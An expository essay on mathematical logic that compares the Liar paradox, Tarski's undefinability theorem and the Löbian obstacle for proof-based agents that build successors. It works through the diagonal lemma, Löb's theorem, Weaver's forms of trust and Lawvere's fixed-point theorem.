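# Does the Löbian obstacle to self-trusting agents share one source with the Liar paradox and Tarski's theorem?

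## The Liar, Curry's paradox and Tarski's theorem

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of agents that reason by formal proof. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is good, and is considering whether to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule for acting. To approve the design once and for all, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the agent cannot prove this even about its own proofs.

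Two older results look much like the Löbian obstacle. The Liar paradox, usually credited to Eubulides the Megarian in the fourth century BC, concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is. Tarski's theorem, which the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published in 1933, turns the paradox into a mathematical result by showing that a language containing enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In all three cases, the trouble starts when a system of statements is applied to its own statements. Whether the likeness goes any deeper is a harder question, and even stating it properly takes a few tools from logic.

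### Theories, codes and □

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and it is formal because a program can decide whether any finite list of formulas is a correct proof. Below, T is always a consistent theory (it never proves both a sentence and its negation) whose axioms a program can list and which is strong enough for arithmetic. T stands for what an agent can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, is already strong enough for the main constructions. Peano arithmetic, the usual choice, adds the principle of induction.

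Such a theory is about numbers, so a sentence about sentences has to be expressed through a numerical code. Kurt Gödel found the method in 1931. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol gets a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke that means "plus one", 5 for "=" and 11 for the first variable. To code a string of symbols, one raises successive primes to the symbols' numbers and multiplies the results. The string "0 = 0" has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. To decode a number, one factors it into primes and reads off the exponents. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², so it codes the string "0′", the theory's name for the number one. Every number has only one prime factorization, so no two strings share a code. The code of a sentence φ is written ⌜φ⌝.

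Proofs are lists of formulas, so they have codes too. "x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y" is therefore a relation between numbers, Prf(x, y). It is tedious to write out, but it is the same kind of relation as "x divides y". For any two particular numbers, T proves that the relation holds if it does, and that it fails if it doesn't. Let □φ abbreviate "there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)". This is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when φ has a proof in T.

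If T proves φ, then some number codes the proof. T can prove that this number does so, and therefore also proves □φ. If T does not prove φ, then T can prove of each number separately that it does not code a proof of φ. But to prove that □φ is false, T would have to prove this for all numbers at once, and it has no general way of doing that.

### The diagonal lemma

Any number can replace the variable in a formula, including the formula's own code. For example, the symbols in "x = x" have the numbers 11, 5 and 11, so the formula's code is 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹¹ = 24,300,000,000,000. Replacing each x with that number gives the true sentence "24,300,000,000,000 = 24,300,000,000,000".

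This sentence contains the code of the formula it came from. It does not contain its own code, which is far larger. The diagonal lemma closes the gap: for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* needs only one auxiliary function. Let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number n for the variable in the formula with code m. This function is computable, and T can represent it.

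1. Let B(x) be the formula "sub(x, x) has the property A".
2. B(x) has a code. Call it k.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k), in other words "sub(k, k) has the property A".
4. To work out sub(k, k), take the formula with code k, which is B(x), and put k in for x. The result is B(k), which is D. So sub(k, k) is ⌜D⌝, and T can prove that it is.
5. Therefore T proves that D holds if and only if ⌜D⌝ has the property A.

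No paradox arises if, for example, A is "is even". D is then equivalent to the statement that D's own code is even. Every code under the coding above has a factor of 2, so D is true and T proves it.

Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects logicians' complaints about this proof, including Vann McGee's remark that the lemma has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A, because the lemma gives only a provable equivalence. D and A(⌜D⌝) are different sentences with different codes, and they need not mean the same thing. The derivations below use only the equivalence.

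### Two derivations

Suppose now that T has a formula Tr(x) that is supposed to express "x is the code of a true sentence". Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, laid down a minimum that any such formula must meet. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. In symbols this is the truth schema, with one instance for each sentence φ:

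Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "not Tr(x)" gives the Liar sentence, λ.

1. λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Tr(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, by the truth schema for λ.
3. Tr(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), from 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction. If Tr(⌜λ⌝) holds then it fails, so it fails, and then by the same line it holds.

Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, shows that a paradox like the Liar can arise without the word "not". For any sentence φ, applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if Tr(x), then φ" gives the Curry sentence γ, which is equivalent to "if γ is true, then φ".

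1. γ ↔ (Tr(⌜γ⌝) → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Tr(⌜γ⌝) ↔ γ, by the truth schema for γ.
3. Assume Tr(⌜γ⌝).
4. γ, from 2 and 3.
5. Tr(⌜γ⌝) → φ, from 1 and 4.
6. φ, from 3 and 5.
7. Tr(⌜γ⌝) → φ, since the assumption in line 3 led to φ.
8. γ, from 1 and 7.
9. Tr(⌜γ⌝), from 2 and 8.
10. φ, from 7 and 9.

The argument works for any φ, so it proves everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists. If φ is "0 = 1", the Curry sentence amounts to the Liar sentence, since "if this is true, then 0 = 1" in effect denies its own truth. The general version is more troublesome than the Liar because it needs only weaker assumptions about logic, and a special treatment of negation does not block it.

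The derivation uses the truth schema in both directions, from "γ is true" to γ in line 4 and from γ to "γ is true" in line 9. It also uses the assumption in line 3 twice, to reach line 4 and to reach line 6. The standard proof of Löb's theorem has nearly the same steps, with provability in place of truth.

### Tarski's theorem, in two forms

The Liar derivation is already a proof of Tarski's theorem. All that changes is the attitude one takes to the last line. Read as an argument about the English word "true", it ends in an absurdity. Read as an argument about T, it refutes an assumption:

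*Syntactic form.* If T is consistent, then for no formula Tr(x) does T prove every instance of the truth schema.

If T proved every instance of the schema, it would prove the one for λ and, with the diagonal lemma, line 3, so it would be inconsistent. Adding Tr as a new symbol, with the schema as axioms, also gives an inconsistent theory, because the diagonal lemma applies to formulas containing the new symbol too.

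*Semantic form.* No formula of arithmetic is true of exactly those numbers that are codes of true arithmetical sentences.

This form concerns what the language of arithmetic can express when its sentences have their ordinary meaning, and it does not involve axioms or proofs. Suppose some formula Γ(x) held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The diagonal lemma would then give a sentence that is true if and only if Γ fails for its code, and therefore true if and only if it is not true.

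The syntactic form covers theories with false axioms, provided they are consistent, whereas the semantic form presupposes that there is a fact about which arithmetical sentences are true. The semantic form can still be derived from the syntactic one by taking all the true sentences of arithmetic as T's axioms. This is allowed because the proof of the syntactic form never uses the condition that a program can list T's axioms.

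Salehi shows that the semantic form of Tarski's theorem and the diagonal lemma can each be derived from the other. Assume that no formula defines truth, and take any formula A(x). Its negation, ¬A(x), does not define truth, so there must be a sentence θ for which "¬A(⌜θ⌝) if and only if θ" is false. Then "A(⌜θ⌝) if and only if θ" is true, which is what the lemma states, except with "true" in place of "provable in T". Any two theorems are equivalent in the trivial sense that both hold, so the equivalence is interesting mainly because the derivation is so short.

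It also means that any proof of Tarski's theorem that doesn't use the diagonal lemma gives a new proof of this version of the lemma. One such proof that Salehi presents starts from Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the least number that no short phrase describes". If arithmetic could define truth, it could also define "some formula with fewer than z symbols picks out the number y". One could then write a formula for "x is the least number that no formula with fewer than N symbols picks out", and choose N so that this formula itself has fewer than N symbols. Only finitely many formulas are that short, so there is such a least number, and the formula picks it out, which is a contradiction. Salehi leaves open whether the argument is really free of circularity, and the doubt seems fair, since N depends on the length of the formula that contains it.

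### Tarski's remedy

Tarski traced the Liar to two assumptions. One is that the language is "semantically closed", meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and that every instance of the truth schema can be asserted in it. The other is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. He thought it hardly worth discussing the consequences of giving up the second, so he rejected the first.

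Tarski replaces it with a separation of languages. The *object language* is the one whose sentences are under discussion, and the definition of truth for it belongs to a different language, the *metalanguage*. Truth for the metalanguage must in turn be defined in a further language above it. This makes a hierarchy L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, in which each language after the first has a truth predicate only for the sentences of the languages below it. The metalanguage must also be what he called "essentially richer" than the object language, because the Liar would return if one could translate the metalanguage back into the object language. For example, a language that covers sets of numbers as well as numbers is enough to define truth for ordinary arithmetic, but defining truth for that language requires a still stronger one.

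In the hierarchy for arithmetic, a form of the Liar sentence can still be constructed, though accounts of the hierarchy often say it cannot. Let Tr₁ be the predicate in L₁ for truth in L₀. The diagonal lemma still works in L₁ and yields a sentence equivalent to "Tr₁ does not apply to this sentence". But that sentence belongs to L₁, and the truth schema for Tr₁ covers only the sentences of L₀, so line 2 of the Liar derivation is unavailable. The sentence is true, and expressing that requires the truth predicate of L₂.

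The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people now consider the hierarchical approach heavy-handed, and repeats an example from Saul Kripke's 1975 work. Nixon asserts that all of Jones's utterances about Watergate are true, and Jones asserts that most of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. In the hierarchy, each sentence would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet both remarks are ordinary, and they produce a paradox only in the unusual case where everything else Jones said is true and exactly half of Nixon's other utterances are false.

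### Consistent but wrong about the numbers

A repair that removes the contradiction may still leave another problem, the most important being *ω-inconsistency*. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula A(x), it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for every number, and also proves that some number fails A. These theorems do not contradict each other outright, because a contradiction would need all the infinitely many instances together, and a proof can use only finitely many.

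The diagonal lemma provides an example. Applying it to "x has no proof in T" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G, because it can check the proof, and it would also prove ¬□G, by the equivalence. T is consistent, so it does not prove G, and one can therefore add ¬G to T as an axiom without contradiction. The enlarged theory proves □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G in T. But no number does, and for each number n the theory proves A(n), where A(x) is "x does not code a proof of G in T".

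A *model* of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The enlarged theory is consistent, so it has models. In each of them, some element must serve as the code of a proof of G, but 0, 1, 2 and every other natural number have been ruled out. Every model must therefore contain additional, "infinite" elements that come after all the natural numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would be convinced that a proof of G exists, even though no search could ever find one.

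### What "the same source" could mean

The question is hard to answer partly because the three results are different kinds of thing. The Liar is an argument from believable premises to a contradiction, so we must reject a premise or a step of the reasoning. Tarski's theorem is proved and contradicts nothing, so we have to accept it. The Löbian obstacle is also a theorem, but it is about proof. The sentences of the form □φ → φ that the agent fails to prove may all be true, whereas the instances of the truth schema cannot all be true for a language that contains its own truth predicate.

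Self-reference, the obvious candidate for a common source, is not enough to produce a paradox and may not be necessary for one. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is merely false. In 1985, Stephen Yablo found an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the *later* ones are untrue, which leads to a contradiction although no sentence on the list seems to refer to itself. (Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are untrue, including the next one. But the next one states only that the sentences after it are untrue, and they are, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence on the list is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, so the first is true, which is again a contradiction.) Yablo held that self-reference plays no part here, the philosopher Graham Priest held that it does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia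 of Philosophy describes the dispute as ongoing.

"The same source" might mean that one construction produces all three results, as a theorem of William Lawvere's suggests. It might also mean that one result is basic and the other two follow from it, or that all three rest on one premise that could be given up. Priest's principle is "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". Not everyone accepts it, but it suggests testing whether a repair that blocks one of the results also blocks the other two.

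In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski traced "the real source of the antinomy of the liar" to the universality of everyday language, which has the means to discuss the truth of anything one can express in it. According to the article's subtitle, the Liar "reappears in formalized languages" as an argument that some truths have no proof. But the language of arithmetic is not universal in this sense, since it cannot define its own truth. It can define provability in T, which is all Löb's theorem needs. So either the Liar has a more fundamental source than the one Tarski identified, or the Löbian obstacle has a different source.

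## How Löb's theorem stops an agent trusting its successor

As far as anyone can tell, everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true. But Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic can prove this about itself only in cases where the proof is of no use. A consistent theory T proves an instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema only when T already proves φ.

### The derivability conditions

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three properties of provability, the *derivability conditions*. They hold for all sentences φ and χ:

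- *Necessitation.* If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- *Distribution over implication.* T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- *Provable provability.* T proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because T can prove that any actual proof of φ is a proof of φ. Distribution holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding the line χ gives a proof of χ, and T can prove that this always works. Provable provability takes the most work to establish, since it requires carrying out the argument for necessitation inside T. For every sentence φ, including those with no proof, T must prove that if φ has a proof, then so does □φ.

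Necessitation applies only to T's theorems, so it does not let T prove φ → □φ for every φ. Gödel's sentence G, which T proves equivalent to ¬□G, is a counterexample. Since T proves G → ¬□G, also proving G → □G would make it refute G, even though G is true.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) formalizes these arguments in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It shows that the standard provability formula meets the three conditions, for which a fragment of Peano arithmetic with restricted induction is enough. Separately, it derives Löb's theorem for *any* predicate that meets the conditions, in any theory for which the diagonal lemma holds. The theorem therefore does not depend on how one codes formulas or arranges proofs, as long as the provability predicate meets the conditions.

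### The proof

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. To prove this, suppose T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x has a proof in T, then φ" gives a sentence ψ. This ψ is the counterpart of the Curry sentence, with provability in place of truth. T proves every line below.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from 1 by necessitation.
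3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from 2 by distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 3 by distribution.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by provable provability.
6. □ψ → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by supposition.
8. □ψ → φ, from 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from 1 and 8.
10. □ψ, from 9 by necessitation.
11. φ, from 8 and 10.

In Curry's paradox, the truth schema allowed a step from "γ is true" to γ, but Löb's proof has no corresponding step from □ψ to ψ. Lines 2 to 6 use only facts about provability, so they reach □φ instead of φ. The supposition in line 7 then allows the step from □φ to φ. It concerns only φ, which need not refer to itself or to provability.

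Löb's theorem applies, for example, to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T can prove even the cautious statement "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Because T proves that 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), the usual arithmetic statement that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

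### A1 builds A0

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a problem about agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, released a draft of the paper in June 2013. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), tiling agents have decision systems that "will approve the construction of highly similar agents", with similar goals. Each successor repeats the original's design, as floor tiles repeat a pattern.

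In the simplest version, an agent A1 has a goal and can build a second agent, A0, to pursue it. A0 performs an action b only after proving in T that b leads to the goal. A1 follows the same rule, so it may build A0 only if it can prove, also in T, that building A0 leads to the goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* says an agent "trusts" its successors when it can formally prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

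As an example, take two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. The goal is for the registers to hold numbers with the sum 8 and the product 12. Writing 2 and 6, in either order, achieves this, and no other pair does. Let S(x, y) stand for "writing x and y leads to the goal". As long as the registers keep whatever A0 writes into them, S(x, y) comes down to a piece of arithmetic, that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. A1 would like to reason as follows, for any x and y:

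1. A0 writes x and y only if it has proved S(x, y).
2. A0's proofs are proofs in T.
3. So if A0 writes x and y, then □S(x, y).
4. □S(x, y) → S(x, y).
5. So if A0 writes x and y, then S(x, y).

A1 can establish lines 1 to 3 by inspecting A0's program. Line 5 is the conclusion A1 needs. A0 might find no proof and write nothing, but in this model an outcome in which nothing changes is acceptable. Line 4 goes from "A0 proved it" to "it is so", and A1 cannot prove that step.

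For example, S(5, 5) is false, and T proves this, since 5 + 5 is 10. If A1 could also prove line 4 for this pair, it could conclude that T does not prove S(5, 5). But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so if a theory proves that even one sentence is unprovable in it, it also proves its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules that out. A1 therefore knows that 5 and 5 would be the wrong numbers and that A0 writes nothing without a proof, but it cannot rule out that A0 will find a proof that 5 + 5 = 8.

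In a case this small, A1 could run A0's program and see that it writes 2 and 6, or solve the problem itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule out such shortcuts because of what they call the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If a parent could work out in advance everything its successor will do, the successor would not be any cleverer than the parent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the parent has to reason about the successor abstractly. They would like the parent to be able to argue that the successor reasons much as the parent does, that the parent's own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is therefore sound too.

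### Trusting less

Perhaps the problem arises because A1 asks for the full soundness schema. It needs the schema only for sentences of the form "b leads to the goal", so one might hope that restricting the schema to those sentences would avoid the problem.

It isn't, because the proof of Löb's theorem above uses the schema for only one φ. If T proves □S(5, 5) → S(5, 5), then T proves S(5, 5), whatever else it can or can't prove about its own soundness. If T proves the corresponding instance for every action, it also proves, for each one, that the action leads to the goal. A1 can have line 4 for 2 and 6, but only because it can prove S(2, 6) without help from A0.

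Giving the two agents different theories of similar strength does not help either, if each is to trust the other. Suppose A1 reasons in T, A0 reasons in another theory U, and each theory proves every instance of the other's soundness schema. Then we can argue within T that if T proves φ, U can prove that T does, by checking the proof. U also proves that if T proves φ, then φ is true, so U proves φ. Since U is sound, φ is true. T has therefore proved its own soundness schema, so it is inconsistent.

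### The descending chain

Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, including the version for formulas with a variable ("for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)"). If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 in T, then line 4 is an axiom for A1, so A1 can approve A0. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because T+1 contains the soundness schema for T but not for T+1.

For the same reason, A1 could not have built an A0 that reasons in T+1. To do that, A1 would have to reason in T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on upwards. An agent that reasons in T+1000 can build one that reasons in T+999, and so on down, until after a thousand generations the agent reasons only in T. That agent can still act, but it cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T.

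The successor really is weaker than the agent that builds it. In the hydra game, which the logicians Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris introduced in 1982, a hydra is a finite branching tree. Hercules cuts off one head in each round, and the hydra then grows copies of part of what is left, with more copies in later rounds. Kirby and Paris showed that Hercules always wins, whichever heads he cuts off, and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. For each particular height, Peano arithmetic does prove that he beats every hydra of that height, and it even proves that it has such a proof for every height. If T is Peano arithmetic, an agent that reasons in T+1 needs only the soundness schema to conclude that Hercules always wins, but the successor it builds, which reasons in T, cannot prove this.

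Starting at an infinite level does not let the chain of successors continue forever. The *ordinals* extend the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Let T+ω be the theory with the axioms of T+n for every finite n. An agent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor that reasons in T+n for any finite n, such as T+1000. But it has to choose a particular n, and the chain is finite from then on. Starting at ω + ω only delays this choice. The first agent might choose a successor that reasons in T+(ω + 5), the next agents might use T+(ω + 4) and T+(ω + 3), and a few generations later an agent that reasons in T+ω must choose a finite n.

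No ordinal is large enough to avoid this. Every collection of ordinals has a smallest member, but a sequence that went down forever would have none. So every descending chain of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, even though nobody can put a limit on its length before the first agent has chosen.

### Four forms of the problem

The obvious repair is to change the rule for acting and leave the theory alone. If A1 can't get from □φ to φ, its designers could let it act once it has proved □φ. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver examines how far this repair works. He imagines a machine M that reasons in a theory T and may perform a particular action once it has proved a particular sentence φ. He describes four situations in which M should be able to act but can't, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and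 Herreshoff.

In the case of *naturalistic trust*, M has built an assistant that also reasons in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. M knows exactly how the assistant works, so it knows that □φ. But it still can't act on φ until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

*Reflective trust* concerns M's own proofs and involves no assistant. M may find a short proof that φ has a proof, and even a procedure that would produce one, but the proof of φ may be too long for M to write out before the end of the universe. Again M has □φ and needs φ.

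Changing the rule so that M may act on □φ whenever it may act on φ solves both problems, because M can then rely on the assistant's conclusions and its own.

*Reflectively coherent trust* is harder to achieve. Suppose M may act only if A(n) holds for every number n. M might be able to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Weaver does not find this worrying in itself, since each case might hold for its own reasons. But if M has also proved that, for every n, T proves A(n), it seems absurd for M not to conclude that A(n) holds for every n. M still cannot draw that conclusion, and the new rule doesn't help, because "for every n, T proves A(n)" is a different sentence from "T proves that for every n, A(n)". The hydra game is an example, with Peano arithmetic as T.

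A theory is *reflectively coherent* if this never happens, so that whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)" it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the kind at issue is reflectively coherent. Let A(n) be the formula "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can argue as follows:

1. Take any number n. Either n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, a finite computation confirms this, so T proves A(n).
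3. If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, so T proves A(n).
4. Hence, for every n, T proves A(n).

If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove that A(n) holds for every n. That is the statement that T is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem a consistent T cannot prove it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one can design a reflectively coherent theory, and Weaver proved that one cannot, given the requirement as he states it. His proof leaves open a weaker requirement, in which the agent generalises only from proofs in some other theory, or only under a condition that it cannot prove to hold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own constructions can satisfy at most this weaker requirement. One of them is an infinite sequence of theories, each of which has a guarded form of the soundness schema for the next.

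A1's difficulty with the registers is closer to this case than to the case of the assistant's report. When A1 decides whether to build A0, it has no finished proof to trust, only the general statement that for all x and y, if A0 writes them, then T proves S(x, y). That statement does not have the form □φ, so allowing A1 to act on □φ in place of φ doesn't help.

Weaver got the remaining case, *disjunctive trust*, from Cameron Freer. Suppose M is allowed to act if it proves any of φ, □φ, □□φ and so on, and that it proves "φ or □φ". Either φ is true, or it has a proof and is therefore true, so M should be free to act. But M isn't allowed to act on "φ or □φ", and it may be unable to prove any of the sentences it is allowed to act on. Gödel's sentence G is an example. T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it proves "G or □G". If T's theorems are true, it proves none of G, □G, □□G and so on.

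One might try to catch all such cases at once by letting M act on a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "φ or □ψ". The diagonal lemma supplies one. It looks like a tidy way of requiring that φ should come out at some depth or other. Unfortunately T proves □ψ → ψ directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem it proves ψ, no matter what φ was. With φ as S(5, 5), M writes 5 and 5 into the registers. (In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability has a proof. It was his question that Löb's theorem answered.)

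Weaver considers two other ways out. The first is to let M act on any sentence that becomes φ when all its boxes are deleted. But deletion can turn a theorem into a falsehood. Peano arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Without the boxes for "it can prove", this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1". The second is to add a truth predicate to T, so that M can spell out the reasoning that made "φ or □φ" sufficient. If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, the Liar makes the theory inconsistent. If it applies only to sentences of the original theory, M has no guarantee for proofs that use the new predicate. Weaver adds that a partly self-applicable truth predicate like the one Kripke proposed would do no better, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory. His own remedy is a predicate for "assertible",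 with a weaker logic.

Weaver's treatment of truth predicates is relevant to the comparison with Tarski. Adding a separate metalanguage is enough to stop the Liar, but adding one here only moves the agent up a level, where it faces the same difficulty with a stronger theory, much as in the descending chain.

### Whether it matters

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor beforehand, but it doesn't prevent the agent from building one. An agent that doesn't insist on proof, as human engineers mostly don't, can go ahead. The obstacle shows that an agent which changes itself only after proving the change is good can hardly change itself at all, even though this is a natural way to describe a careful self-modifying agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the obstacle would block AI. Their abstract describes technical methods of avoiding it and presents the paper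 as a partial treatment of some "underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the difficulty may look like an artefact of formal logic, because any practical agent will have to reason under uncertainty. They offer two replies. First, people already use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent about to rewrite itself might have good reason to do the same. Second, early attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences had already met many of the same obstacles. The second reply seems stronger because it does not depend on a guess about how future systems will check their work.

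A more radical objection is that there was never an obstacle. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this within that logic. This belief covers proofs from any source, so the agent will also expect the conclusions of another agent's proofs to hold.

For a finished proof this seems right, and it is in effect Weaver's changed rule for acting. To build a successor, however, A1 has to combine its belief that T is sound with what it knows about A0's program and derive a conclusion about everything A0 might do. When A1 uses the belief as a premise, it is reasoning in T+1, and it can approve an A0 that reasons in T. But if A0 is to build successors of its own, it will need the same premise, and then A1 must trust T+1. An agent can therefore use the belief as a premise only by adding it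 to its theory, which starts the chain.

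## The view that one diagonal argument lies behind them all

The simplest answer is that the three results have the same proof. In 1891 Georg Cantor used a *diagonal argument* to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, and the proofs of Gödel and Tarski follow a similar pattern. In 1969 William Lawvere generalized the pattern into a theorem about fixed points. If Löb's theorem is also an instance of Lawvere's, that is a good reason to think the Löbian obstacle shares its source with the Liar.

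### Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere worked in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, but the theorem can also be stated for ordinary sets. Let E be a set of names and P a set of values. Each name in E stands for a function that assigns a value in P to every name in E, including its own. Let f(e, x) be the value that the function named e assigns to x.

By Lawvere's theorem for sets, if every function from E to P has a name in E, then every function g from P to itself has a fixed point, a value p with g(p) = p.

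Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a proof that takes only a few steps:

1. For any map g, let h be the function h(x) = g(f(x, x)).
2. By assumption, h has a name. Call it a, so that f(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Put a itself in for x. Then f(a, a) = h(a).
4. By the definition of h, h(a) = g(f(a, a)). So f(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Mathematicians often use the theorem in reverse. If some map g has no fixed point, then some function has no name, and h is one. Suppose, for example, that E has the three members a, b and c, that P is {0, 1}, and that the names stand for these functions:

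| | at a | at b | at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| function named a | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| function named b | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| function named c | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| h | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point. The diagonal is 1, 0, 1, and swapping each value gives h. This function differs from the one named a at a, from the one named b at b, and from the one named c at c, so it has no name. Counting also shows that some functions have no name, since there are eight functions from E to P and only three names, but the diagonal argument works even when E is infinite. Adding a fourth name d for h still leaves some function without a name, because every function then needs a value at d as well, and the new diagonal function differs from the one named d at d.

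Cantor's theorem is the case in which each member of a set E names a subset of E. The values 1 and 0 stand for "in the subset" and "not in it". The function h then picks out the members of E that are not in the subset they name. These members form a subset that no member of E names, so a set always has more subsets than members.

With ordinary sets, the theorem gives only impossibility results. If P has two or more values, some map from P to itself has no fixed point, so, as Higuchi points out, the assumption can hold only when P has exactly one value. It can hold for a larger P if we consider only a restricted class of functions. In Higuchi's example, the names and the values are all sets of whole numbers, and each set works as a list of coded instructions. The number 14 codes "always output 4", and 98 codes "output 7 if the input contains both 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore names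 a function that turns {1} into {4}, and {1, 2} into {4, 7}. Adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output, so no list of these instructions can turn every set into its complement. Every function these lists produce has a fixed point. For example, the function that adds 1 to each number in a set and then includes 0 leaves the set of all whole numbers unchanged.

### The Liar and Tarski's theorem

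*A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) restates Lawvere's argument for readers who know no category theory. Lawvere's examples were Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox, the undefinability of satisfaction (the relation between a formula and an object it is true of), Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Yanofsky adds the Liar, several related paradoxes, and results about computability, computational complexity and formal languages.

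To get the Liar, let E be a set of English phrases that each form a sentence when placed after something in quotation marks. Let f(p, q) be the truth value of the sentence made of q in quotation marks followed by p. The philosopher W. V. Quine's phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" then names the function h for the map that swaps true and false. Writing this phrase after its own quotation gives a version of the Liar, whose truth value would have to be a fixed point of the swap.

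One common response to the Liar is that some sentences are meaningless, and so neither true nor false. Yanofsky shows that the argument also works with three values. The map that takes "true" to "false", and takes both "false" and "meaningless" to "true", has no fixed point, so the paradox returns in any language that can express this map. A negation that leaves "meaningless" unchanged has a fixed point, so a language can contain a Liar sentence without contradiction if this is the only negation it can express.

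For Tarski's theorem, let E be the set of arithmetical formulas with one variable, and let f(A, B) be the truth value of A(⌜B⌝). There are far more functions from E to the truth values than there are formulas, so most of these functions have no name, but the proof uses a name only for h. Suppose a formula Tr(x) defined truth. Then ¬Tr(sub(x, x)) would hold of the code of B exactly when B(⌜B⌝) is false, so this formula would name h, and the swap would have a fixed point. The swap has none, so no formula defines truth. Applying ¬Tr(sub(x, x)) to its own code gives the same Liar sentence that the diagonal lemma produced earlier.

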